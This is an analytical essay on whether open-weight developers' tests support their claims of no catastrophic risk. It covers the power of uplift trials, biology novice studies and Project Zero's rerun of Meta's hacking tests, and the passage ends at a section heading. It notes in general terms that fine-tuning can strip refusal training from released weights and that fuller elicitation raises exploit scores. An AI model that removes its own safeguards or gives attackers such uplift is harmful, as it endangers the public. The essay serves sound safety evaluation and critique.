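# Outside critiques of open-weight developers' claims that their releases add no catastrophic risk

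## What open-weight developers claim, and what the claim assumes

A large language model produces text by running its input through a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. These numbers hold what the model learned in training, so anyone who has them has the model. Many AI companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, running the model on customers' requests and sending back the answers. Other companies release open-weight models by posting the weights online, where anyone can download, run and change them.

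The hardware needed can be modest. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which includes many laptops.

Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model in 2026, argues that open weights let outside researchers inspect a model, stress-test it and find its weak points. Meta adds that openness guards against a few companies holding all the power. Even people who want tighter rules accept much of this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, lists startups, educators and governments among those who gain access to otherwise unavailable tools.

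After publishing a model's weights, a company can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies people already have. Nor can it control those copies as it could a model it hosts, by watching for misuse, filtering requests, closing accounts, retraining the model or switching it off. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain gpt-oss to get past its refusals or make it better at causing harm, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

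Models learn to decline harmful requests, such as one for help culturing a pathogen, through refusal training. This training is one of several barriers on a hosted model, but on an open-weight model its effects are in the weights that an attacker downloads. The attacker can then remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Hospitals and software firms use the same technique to adapt open models to their own work.

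Most of the argument about catastrophic risk concerns biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and it uses two quantities that are easy to confuse, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. If a novice completes a task with probability p₀ using some other resource, and with probability p₁ using the model, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Researchers estimate it with an uplift trial, in which they give some people the model and others a baseline resource, often the internet alone, and compare how the groups do. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from what attackers can already get, so its baseline has to include the models already in circulation.

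A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose, hypothetically, that a novice succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time with the internet, 12 percent with the best open-weight model already available, and 13 percent with a new one. The new model gives 8 percentage points of uplift over the internet and 1 over the older model. Both figures are correct, and a developer and a critic could each quote a different one in good faith. Neither figure measures risk by itself, because expected harm also depends on how many people try, how many other steps an attack requires, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

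Any such measurement also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch lists some ordinary reasons a test score can be too low. The tester may withhold a tool the task requires, or the model may give up early or put a right answer in the wrong format. Real users can fix all of these problems. Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because a model that declines a question may get the same zero as one that cannot answer it.

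### Four positions on release

"Safe to release" can mean different things, most directly that the model gives attackers no significant help. Meta took this position in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and explained its reasoning in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). For chemical and biological weapons, Meta relied on an uplift trial with the internet as the baseline.

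OpenAI's main claim about gpt-oss is that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the "High" capability threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, even after OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned a copy for harm. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or no release. The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High once it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, according to OpenAI's wording as quoted by AI Lab Watch.

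For Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, Meta switched to comparing it with models already released. A technical report, *CWM* (2025), accompanied the release, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a fuller account. Meta chose three open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and its own Llama 4 Maverick, to represent what attackers could already download. The reasoning is that if Code World Model is no more capable than these at dangerous tasks, publishing it gives attackers little they don't already have.

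Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's Beam model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control (the risk that an AI system escapes human direction). The report defines "Limited" partly by the same comparison with similar open-weight models, so a model can earn the rating by resembling those already available.

A developer can also publish weights without making any case about catastrophic risk, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues what developers disclose about their models, dates the release to January 2026 and links to the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The launch announcement from Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, promotes the model's capabilities in coding and vision and its "swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents that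 divide a complex task among themselves.

| Position | Model and date | Developer | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant uplift | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Meta | "have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" |
| Below a capability threshold | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | OpenAI | "did not reach High capability in Biological and Chemical Risk or Cyber risk" |
| No more dangerous than released models | Code World Model, 2025 | Meta | "does not pose additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem" |
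| No more dangerous than released models | Beam, 2026 | Reflection AI | "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models" |
| No safety statement | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi presents "the most powerful open-source model to date" |

The positions overlap in practice. OpenAI supported its threshold claim with a comparison. Its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss may marginally increase the biological capabilities of open models but does not substantially advance them. Meta also places Code World Model in the "moderate" band of its own risk policy, the Frontier AI Framework. That policy describes concrete outcomes, including an automated end-to-end break-in at a well-defended corporate network and the spread of medium-impact chemical or biological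 weapons to people with low or moderate skills.

Still, the claims differ. Meta's statement about Llama is that a study did not find an effect, which is weaker than saying that no effect exists. A model below OpenAI's High threshold may give some uplift, but less than the company's policy treats as a reason to withhold the model. A model that is no worse than its predecessors can still be dangerous if they are dangerous too.

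The strength of the wording also varies within a single release. In the opening summary of the Code World Model report, Meta states without qualification that the release adds no frontier risks. In the introduction, Meta says only that the release is "unlikely to meaningfully increase" cyber, chemical and biological risks beyond the baseline, and the 2025 technical report *CWM* uses the same softer phrase. That phrase doesn't specify how large an increase would have to be to count as meaningful, and OpenAI's "significantly" and Reflection's "material" are imprecise in the same way.

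### From a test result to a release

A developer whose tests found nothing alarming needs six further premises to conclude that releasing the weights adds no catastrophic risk. Developers do not always state these premises.

1. The study could have detected a dangerous effect. A trial with few participants can easily miss a real difference between its groups, and so can a set of questions that are too easy or too far from the real task. Statisticians call the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, the study's statistical power. A null result, meaning an outcome with no statistically significant difference, is reassuring only when the power was high for effects big enough to worry about.

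2. The developer tested the model at full strength. If the testers used weak prompts, withheld useful tools or allowed one attempt where an attacker would make fifty, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A safety argument needs something closer to an upper bound.

3. The version tested is the one attackers will have. Developers disagree openly about this. Meta left malicious fine-tuning, meaning further training to remove refusals or strengthen dangerous abilities, out of its Code World Model tests. It assumed that a malicious user is "not an expert in large language model development", and said it would explore such tests in future. OpenAI holds that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, fine-tuning included.

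4. The developer judged the result against a line it had fixed beforehand. Without one, almost any score can pass. A model that beats human experts on a biology test may still count as safe because the test is only a proxy, and a model that fails the same test counts as safe because it failed. AI Lab Watch complains that companies seldom explain which results would have changed their minds.

5. The baseline was the right one. The internet, human experts and models already released each give a different answer to the question "more dangerous than what?" A comparison with released models has the further difficulty that somebody must choose which ones count, and must test them as hard as the new model.

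6. The finding stays true after release. A test describes a model on the day of the test, with the tools of that day. The weights remain available for years, during which other people find better prompts, build better software around the model, and publish derivative models of their own, changed versions that may behave quite differently from the original.

Each of the main criticisms targets one of these premises, which limits what critics can establish. Showing that a trial was too small, for example, removes a reason for thinking the model safe, but showing that the model is dangerous requires separate evidence.

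The importance of each premise also depends on the claim. A claim of no uplift depends heavily on the study's statistical power. A threshold claim depends on elicitation, because a model that scores below the threshold in poor testing may exceed it when more skilled people use it. A comparison with released models can survive fairly crude tests if they are equally crude for every model, because the ranking still holds when all the scores are too low by a similar margin. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the baseline. Moonshot has made no claim about Kimi K2.5 for critics to dispute, so outsiders who want to know about the model's risk have to test it themselves.

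### Who the critics are

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, object that the decision to release a model currently rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standard to guide it. The organizations that contest or check those judgments do quite different kinds of work.

AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project for tracking what AI companies do about safety, argues that companies' test reports mostly fail to support the conclusions drawn from them. It applies this criticism to developers of closed models as well as to Meta. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected within days to the testing of Llama 3.1. Its *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) accused Meta of running "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, runs its own tests on open-weight models. The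 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers its evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, writes tests of laboratory knowledge that several developers use.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. It showed them an early draft of its paper and non-public details of the training data and test set-up, took questions for an hour, and then acted on half of their recommendations. OpenAI does not state in the model card whether it paid them. The reviewers are presumably not free to publish what they saw in confidence, which matters when interpreting their comments on OpenAI or their silence.

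OpenAI tested gpt-oss with SecureBio's virology questions, and Reflection AI used a series of SecureBio's tests on Beam. Reflection ran the tests itself and drew its own conclusions, so a SecureBio benchmark in a safety report is not evidence that SecureBio agrees with the report's conclusions. Some outside testers have closer ties to developers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplied data for Beam's safety training and also tested Beam before its release.

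AI Lab Watch and the Center for AI Policy rely on published documents, so they can say what they like but have few facts to work with. AI Lab Watch concedes that public information does not allow a systematic study of elicitation, and calls its own examples "cherry-picked". The Center for AI Policy qualifies its central complaint about Llama 3.1 with "as far as we can tell". It also has a stake, since it was promoting model legislation that would have required Meta to register Llama 3.1 in advance and put it through basic tests. SaferAI depends less on what developers disclose, because anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it without permission.

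## What a small study that finds nothing can show

The first premise of a low-risk claim is that the developer's study could have detected a dangerous effect. Outsiders can sometimes check this without using the model, because it depends on how many people took part, how the developer grouped them and how often they succeeded. Meta ran two trials with human participants on Llama 3, and Reflection ran one on Beam. None of the three found a statistically significant difference, and both companies counted that as evidence of low risk.

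### Two trials of Llama 3

Meta gave two-person teams six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3. Experts scored the plans, and Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the model made no significant difference.

Meta states that it ran a power analysis beforehand to make sure the sample was large enough. It did not publish the number of teams, their scores or the size of effect it had planned to detect. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the trial would have detected a moderate improvement or only a very large one. The number of teams also matters more than the number of people, because each two-person team produces one plan and receives one score. Forty people would therefore provide twenty data points, split between the groups.

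Meta disclosed more about its cyber trial, which is described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The trial recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them specialists in attacking computer systems and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on a different break-in of similar difficulty with encouragement to use the largest Llama 3 model. The researchers counted the attack phases each person completed, beginning with a survey of the network, and timed each phase.

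With the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases on average and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

A 22 percent gain isn't obviously marginal. The researchers explain that it fell short of significance because the volunteers' success rates varied so much. They give no confidence interval for the gain, so a reader can't tell how much larger the true gain might be. They concede in a table of the study's limitations that "only large effect sizes can be detected".

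Every volunteer also worked the first hour without the model and the second hour with it, so some of the novices' gain may have come from practice. Other influences may have hurt performance with the model. Some sessions could have overrun into scheduled meetings, leaving people rushed in the second hour, and some volunteers hesitated to cut off the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output. Wan and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but their design cannot separate these influences from the effect of Llama 3. If half the volunteers had started with the model, practice would have helped both conditions about equally.

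### Reflection's trial of Beam

Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot. An outside firm recruited people with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and the models had aliases so that participants didn't know which one they were using. Each participant had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with only the model for help. Scientists have already reconstructed that virus and published the work, so the task tested help with a known threat and required no new research. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted pass-or-fail indicators. A fifth of the final score depended on how far the plan progressed through the required stages.

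The Beam users averaged 0.4 and the Kimi users averaged 6.6, though one Kimi user scored 56. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups.

Reflection AI acknowledges that one plan could greatly change a group's average, that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and that the result was not statistically significant. It also treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several, including benchmark scores. It then writes that, given the small sample and the outlier, it can only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

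The claim is stronger than the comparison it replaces, although the word "only" makes it sound more cautious. Everyone in this trial had a model, so the trial has no baseline for measuring uplift and cannot directly show what either model adds to the internet. It can address whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, which is what Reflection needs for its argument that Beam adds little to the models already available.

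Reflection could support part of the conclusion without an internet group if it had a good estimate of p₁, the success rate with Beam, but ten people are too few to provide one. Beam's uplift, p₁ − p₀, can't exceed p₁, whatever the value of p₀, so if almost nobody with Beam succeeds, its uplift on this task must be small.

### What ten people can tell

Suppose, for simplicity, that any score above zero counts as a success. Then one of the ten Beam users succeeded, or 10 percent. Safety depends on the success rate among all the similar people who might use the model, and a sample of ten could easily misrepresent it. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated studies.

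Reflection gives no such interval, but its scores are enough to calculate one. The upper end is the true success rate p at which the chance of getting one success or fewer in ten tries is 2.5 percent. The chance of no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰ and the chance of exactly one is 10p(1 − p)⁹, and these add up to 2.5 percent when p is about 0.445. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of getting at least one success is 2.5 percent. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 2.5 percent when p is about 0.0025.

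The interval therefore runs from about 0.3 percent to 45 percent. With only ten participants, the trial can't rule out that Beam gets almost no novices above zero, or that it gets nearly half of them there. If all ten had scored zero, the upper end would still have been 31 percent. A score above zero is far from a workable plan, so these percentages don't estimate how many novices could build a weapon.

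Adding an internet-only group of the same size would not have helped much. Suppose the true success rate was 10 percent for ten people with only the internet and 30 percent for ten people who also had a model. The difference would be statistically significant in about 14 percent of such trials under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, even in its more lenient one-sided form, which looks only for an increase. If one person in the internet-only group succeeded, at least six of the ten with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant.

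The comparison between Beam and Kimi K3 is no more reliable. The ten Kimi users averaged 6.6, for a total of 66. One scored 56 and eight scored zero, so the remaining person scored about 10. Only one Beam user scored above zero, with about 4, so the whole comparison depends on three people. Without the 56, the Kimi average drops to about 1.1 against Beam's 0.4, and the gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.7.

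Randomly shuffling the participants between the groups leads to the same caution. If the two models were equally useful, chance alone would have decided which group each of the three people who scored points joined. The groups would then differ by at least 6.2 points, in either direction, whenever the people who scored 56 and 10 landed in the same group. That happens 9 times in 19, or 47 percent of the time, so the gap is weak evidence for Reflection's statement that the result gives Beam a "slight observed relative safety advantage."

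Removing the outlier makes sense for describing the typical participant, but it would be a strange way to assess catastrophic risk, because an attack needs only one capable person. The participant who scored 56 is the one a biosecurity expert would most want to understand. Perhaps this person knew more biology than the recruiters realized, was good at questioning the model, or was lucky. A larger trial would help show whether such people turn up once in ten or once in a thousand. The median was zero in both groups and would be the same at either rate.

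### "Not significant" and "shown to be small"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. If the data would not be surprising, researchers cannot reject the assumption of no effect. They also cannot reject other effect sizes that fit the data equally well, which in a small study can include large ones.

To show that an effect is small, researchers must first decide on the largest uplift they could tolerate, then test enough people for the whole confidence interval to fall below that limit. Drug regulators similarly require a company that wants to sell a generic medicine to show that any difference from the original lies within narrow bounds. If the company only had to report no significant difference, its best strategy would be to test as few patients as possible. Developers who rely on a null result have the same incentive, whether or not they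 act on it.

For catastrophic harms, the tolerable limit may be so low that no affordable trial can test for it directly. Suppose that one novice in a thousand would complete some dangerous project with the internet alone, and two in a thousand with a model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that doubling, again with a one-sided test, researchers would need about 18,500 people in each group. So they measure more common outcomes, such as completing one laboratory procedure or answering a question correctly. These make a trial more sensitive but are further from the harm that people fear.

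### A laboratory trial and a computer-based one

The largest public laboratory trial was still too small to answer its main question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work without human guidance for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

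The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with the models (5.2 percent) did this, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters, or with multiplying them by more than two and a half.

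Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group. They calculated that about 150 participants would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting such a gap. The tasks proved much harder than their consultants and pilot tests had suggested, and so few people in either group succeeded that the study lost most of its planned power.

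The paper acknowledges the trial's limited power. At the 6.6 percent success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, and 73 percent for an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 2 means a rise from 6.6 percent to about 12.3 percent, and an odds ratio of 3 means a rise to about 17 percent. By a standard approximation, the trial had about a 39 percent chance of detecting a full doubling of the success rate, to 13.2 percent, so it would have missed a doubling more often than not. It would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one.

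Hong and colleagues then combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. This result is considerably more informative than the null result alone, because it indicates that the models probably helped somewhat and that a multiplication by more than about 2.6 looks unlikely, though no effect remains possible. The estimate applies to single tasks, however, and an attacker would have to complete a series of them.

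Some of the more detailed measurements also favored the models. People with access to the models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of those with access succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. These results deserve less weight than the main one because the researchers looked at many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, they make it hard to read the trial as evidence that the models were useless.

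In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger effect with far fewer people. Their 57 participants worked only on computers ("in silico"), not in a laboratory. The study used eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten participants without technical backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task under one of the two conditions.

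Novices with the models were "4.16 times more accurate", according to the summary, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is large either way, and the interval is well above 1, which would mean no difference. The models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise in which the researchers had given everyone a paper describing the key method, leaving the models less to contribute, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions to the human participants.

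Zhang's study probably found a much larger benefit from AI than Hong's because the tasks were very different. The AI models are an unlikely explanation, since both studies used OpenAI's o3 and the Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 families. Zhang's participants could earn credit by passing on a model's answer, and would often have scored higher if they had done nothing else, because the models working alone frequently beat the novices using them. Hong's participants had to keep cells alive, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone do it. In Hong's DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, so participants with access to them ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

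Each of Zhang's ten non-technical participants answered many questions under both conditions and so served as their own comparison. In Hong's main analysis, each person contributed a single yes-or-no result, and nearly all the results were no. A study with 57 people can therefore have more statistical power than one with 153, though for a different question. Zhang's study has weaknesses too. Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the test questions posted online.

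This comparison raises a problem for the developers' trials. Meta's teams and Reflection's novices only had to write plans, which is closer to Zhang's desk work than to Hong's laboratory work, so the difficulty of handling cells and DNA cannot explain a null result. Llama 3.1 was released a year before either of the larger studies began using the models it tested, and it may have given less help. But a small trial that finds nothing cannot show whether the model gave little help or the test was too weak to detect it.

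### When several studies agree

Developers and their defenders reasonably reply that although any one trial may be too small, several have reached the same result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence then available and concluded that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. The team included employees of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral as well as academics, some of them critics of the industry.

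Two of the trials in their review were larger than Reflection's. RAND, an American research organization, asked 45 people with varied expertise to plan a biological attack in groups. All the groups had the internet, and some also had a language model. Those with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but without enough detail for Peppin and colleagues to judge its significance. An earlier exercise with students had suggested that chatbots could help a great deal, but the reviewers discounted it because nobody in that study worked without a model.

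When several small studies all find no effect, the strength of their combined evidence depends on the power of each study. A trial with a 39 percent chance of detecting a doubling has a 61 percent chance of missing it, and three independent trials like it would all miss it about 23 percent of the time. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence against a doubling. If each trial has only a 14 percent chance of detecting the effect, all three will miss it about 64 percent of the time, so their agreement provides very little evidence against it.

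These trials were not fully independent either. Peppin and colleagues point out that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic work. A weakness in how Gryphon designed tasks or scored plans could have skewed the results of all three in the same direction.

Counting null results also discards information. Two small trials can each show a modest, non-significant gain and together give decent evidence that the gain is real. Statisticians therefore combine the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The estimates in OpenAI's trial leaned towards uplift. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. For the studies that used an internet comparison, Peppin and colleagues report "a non-significant increase in risk", which is a fair description of the data and less reassuring than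 "no uplift".

Their review also dates from 2024. Zhang and colleagues have since found a large and significant advantage over the internet, at least for work on a computer, so a developer can no longer say that every controlled comparison has failed to find one.

Peppin and colleagues also argue that information is only an early part of an attack, a point that does not depend on sample size. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment, make the pathogen and release it, and could fail at any stage. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. On this view, even a real improvement in written plans might hardly change the chance of an attack. Hong's trial gives the argument some support, since most participants failed with or without AI. But it did not test the whole process, because the laboratory was already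 equipped and participants did not have to acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Most of these trials focus on beginners. The reasoning is that beginners vastly outnumber trained biologists, and that the need for expertise has been one of the main barriers to biological weapons. If a model removed that barrier, far more people could become capable of an attack, and even a tiny fraction with bad intentions would be a serious problem.

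The objection is that models may become useful to beginners last. Hong and colleagues note that novices may fail to recognize a wrong answer or not know what to ask next, while an expert can judge a suggestion and ask a precise question. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one step may need only one answer. By the time a model can help a complete novice finish the whole sequence, people like this may have been benefiting for years. Those who have tried biological attacks also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attempted to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an Army biodefense researcher.

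OpenAI's GPT-4 trial loosely fits this view, since biologists gained more than students, though neither gain was significant. In Meta's cyber trial, by contrast, security specialists did slightly worse with Llama 3, and one remarked that the AI was "as bad as I am" at the exercises. A model that makes many mistakes may only slow down someone who already knows the work. Whether experts gain before novices do probably depends on the field and on how good the model is. A trial limited to novices can't answer that question, and Hong's excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

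Experts are harder to test than novices because their abilities vary more. When participants range from researchers three years past a doctorate to professors with twenty years in virology, random assignment may leave one small group much stronger than the other. One solution is to have each expert do two comparable tasks, one with the model and one without, in an order chosen at random for each person, so that experts are compared with themselves. Meta used a similar design in its cyber trial but lost much of the benefit by using the same order for everyone.

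## Whether the model was tested at full strength

Many safety tests involve no human participants. The developer gives the model a set of problems, marks the answers by computer and reports a score. Adding problems takes little work, so these tests can avoid the small samples that weaken trials with people. But the score depends on how the developer set up the test as well as on the model.

### How the set-up changes a score

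A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model first writes out its working (chain-of-thought reasoning), later steps can build on earlier ones. A tester who asks for only the final answer removes that help. Recent models usually reason before answering without being told to, so this problem mostly affects older results.

Tools help in a similar way. With a Python interpreter, a model can do exact arithmetic that it would often get wrong in plain text. If it can also run a program and read the output, it can find its mistakes and try again.

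The importance of any one tool varies. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the usual Python, command-line and text-editing tools from two AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) working on hacking challenges. Scores fell only slightly because the agents found workarounds, though they made more errors. The researchers still concluded that models perform best with a wider set of tools.

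McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. They warn that rigid marking can lower a capable model's score, for instance by rejecting a correct answer given in different units.

The number of attempts may matter most. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and over a 99 percent chance in fifty. Researchers use "pass@10" for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

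A 10 percent score on a single attempt does not always rise with more attempts. A model that always solves the same one problem in ten and never solves the other nine will still score 10 percent after ten attempts. A reader therefore can't calculate pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, from a single-attempt average, so the developer has to run the extra attempts.

Counting the best attempt also makes sense only if the user can recognize it. Someone looking for a software flaw can run each answer and see whether the program crashes, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions might spend weeks on one attempt and never learn which step was wrong. In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch similarly recommends many attempts when they fit the threat, and gives coding as an example.

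Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, according to AI Lab Watch. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve such a model easily. That reasoning applies even where an attacker gets only one try, because a little more work may make the model succeed much more often.

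### Meta's hacking tests and Google's rerun

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests for language models that Meta published in April 2024. One part asked models to exploit flaws in small programs. Meta generated many of the programs automatically so that a model could not have memorized the solutions. The models tested included Meta's own Llama 3 70B-Instruct and CodeLlama-70b, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Meta used GPT-4 Turbo instead of the original GPT-4 because the program that marked the answers required a structured format that GPT-4 did not support.

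None of the models did well, and most scored zero on the buffer overflow problems, which involve programs that accept more data than their reserved memory can hold. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought Meta's tests were unrealistically hard. They work at Project Zero, a Google team that searches for security flaws in software. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single answer, without any reasoning. Meta did query the models several times per problem but averaged the scores, so an occasional success counted for little.

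In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand published a rerun of two categories of Meta's tests using their own system, Naptime. The models could now reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and Naptime automatically checked whether the attempt succeeded. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which were in Meta's study, and added Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not rerun any Llama model, because they included only models with a record of using tools well.

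With up to 20 attempts per problem, GPT-4 Turbo raised the top score from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests. The 0.24 came from a different model, the best performer on the memory corruption tests in Meta's study, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16.

Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt 20 times, which helps separate the effect of extra attempts from that of reasoning and tools. Their buffer overflow scores were:

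| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning and tools raised the score far more than repeated attempts did. The model scored 0.71 in one attempt with Naptime and 0.20 in twenty attempts with Meta's prompt, with the 0.20 coming entirely from partial solutions worth half a point each. The Gemini models gained almost nothing from repeating Meta's prompt because their answers varied less between attempts.

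Meta also never told the models in its prompt that they needed to exploit a memory flaw, and at first Glazunov and Brand didn't either. When they added one sentence explaining the task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. An attacker would presumably tell the model what the task was.

The rise in GPT-4 Turbo's memory corruption score from 0.24 to 0.76 overstates what reasoning and tools added. Glazunov and Brand installed a more reliable crash detector, which caught successes the test had previously missed, and the model's score on a single attempt with Meta's prompt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. They then found that some of Meta's problems had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the corrected problems, with the same crash detector and 20 attempts, the model scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt. The rise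 from 0.32 to 0.55 is therefore a better estimate of what reasoning and tools added.

Naptime may not have tested the models at full strength either. On the uncorrected memory problems, raising the step limit from 16 to 32 increased Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76.

### Whether Meta's conclusion followed

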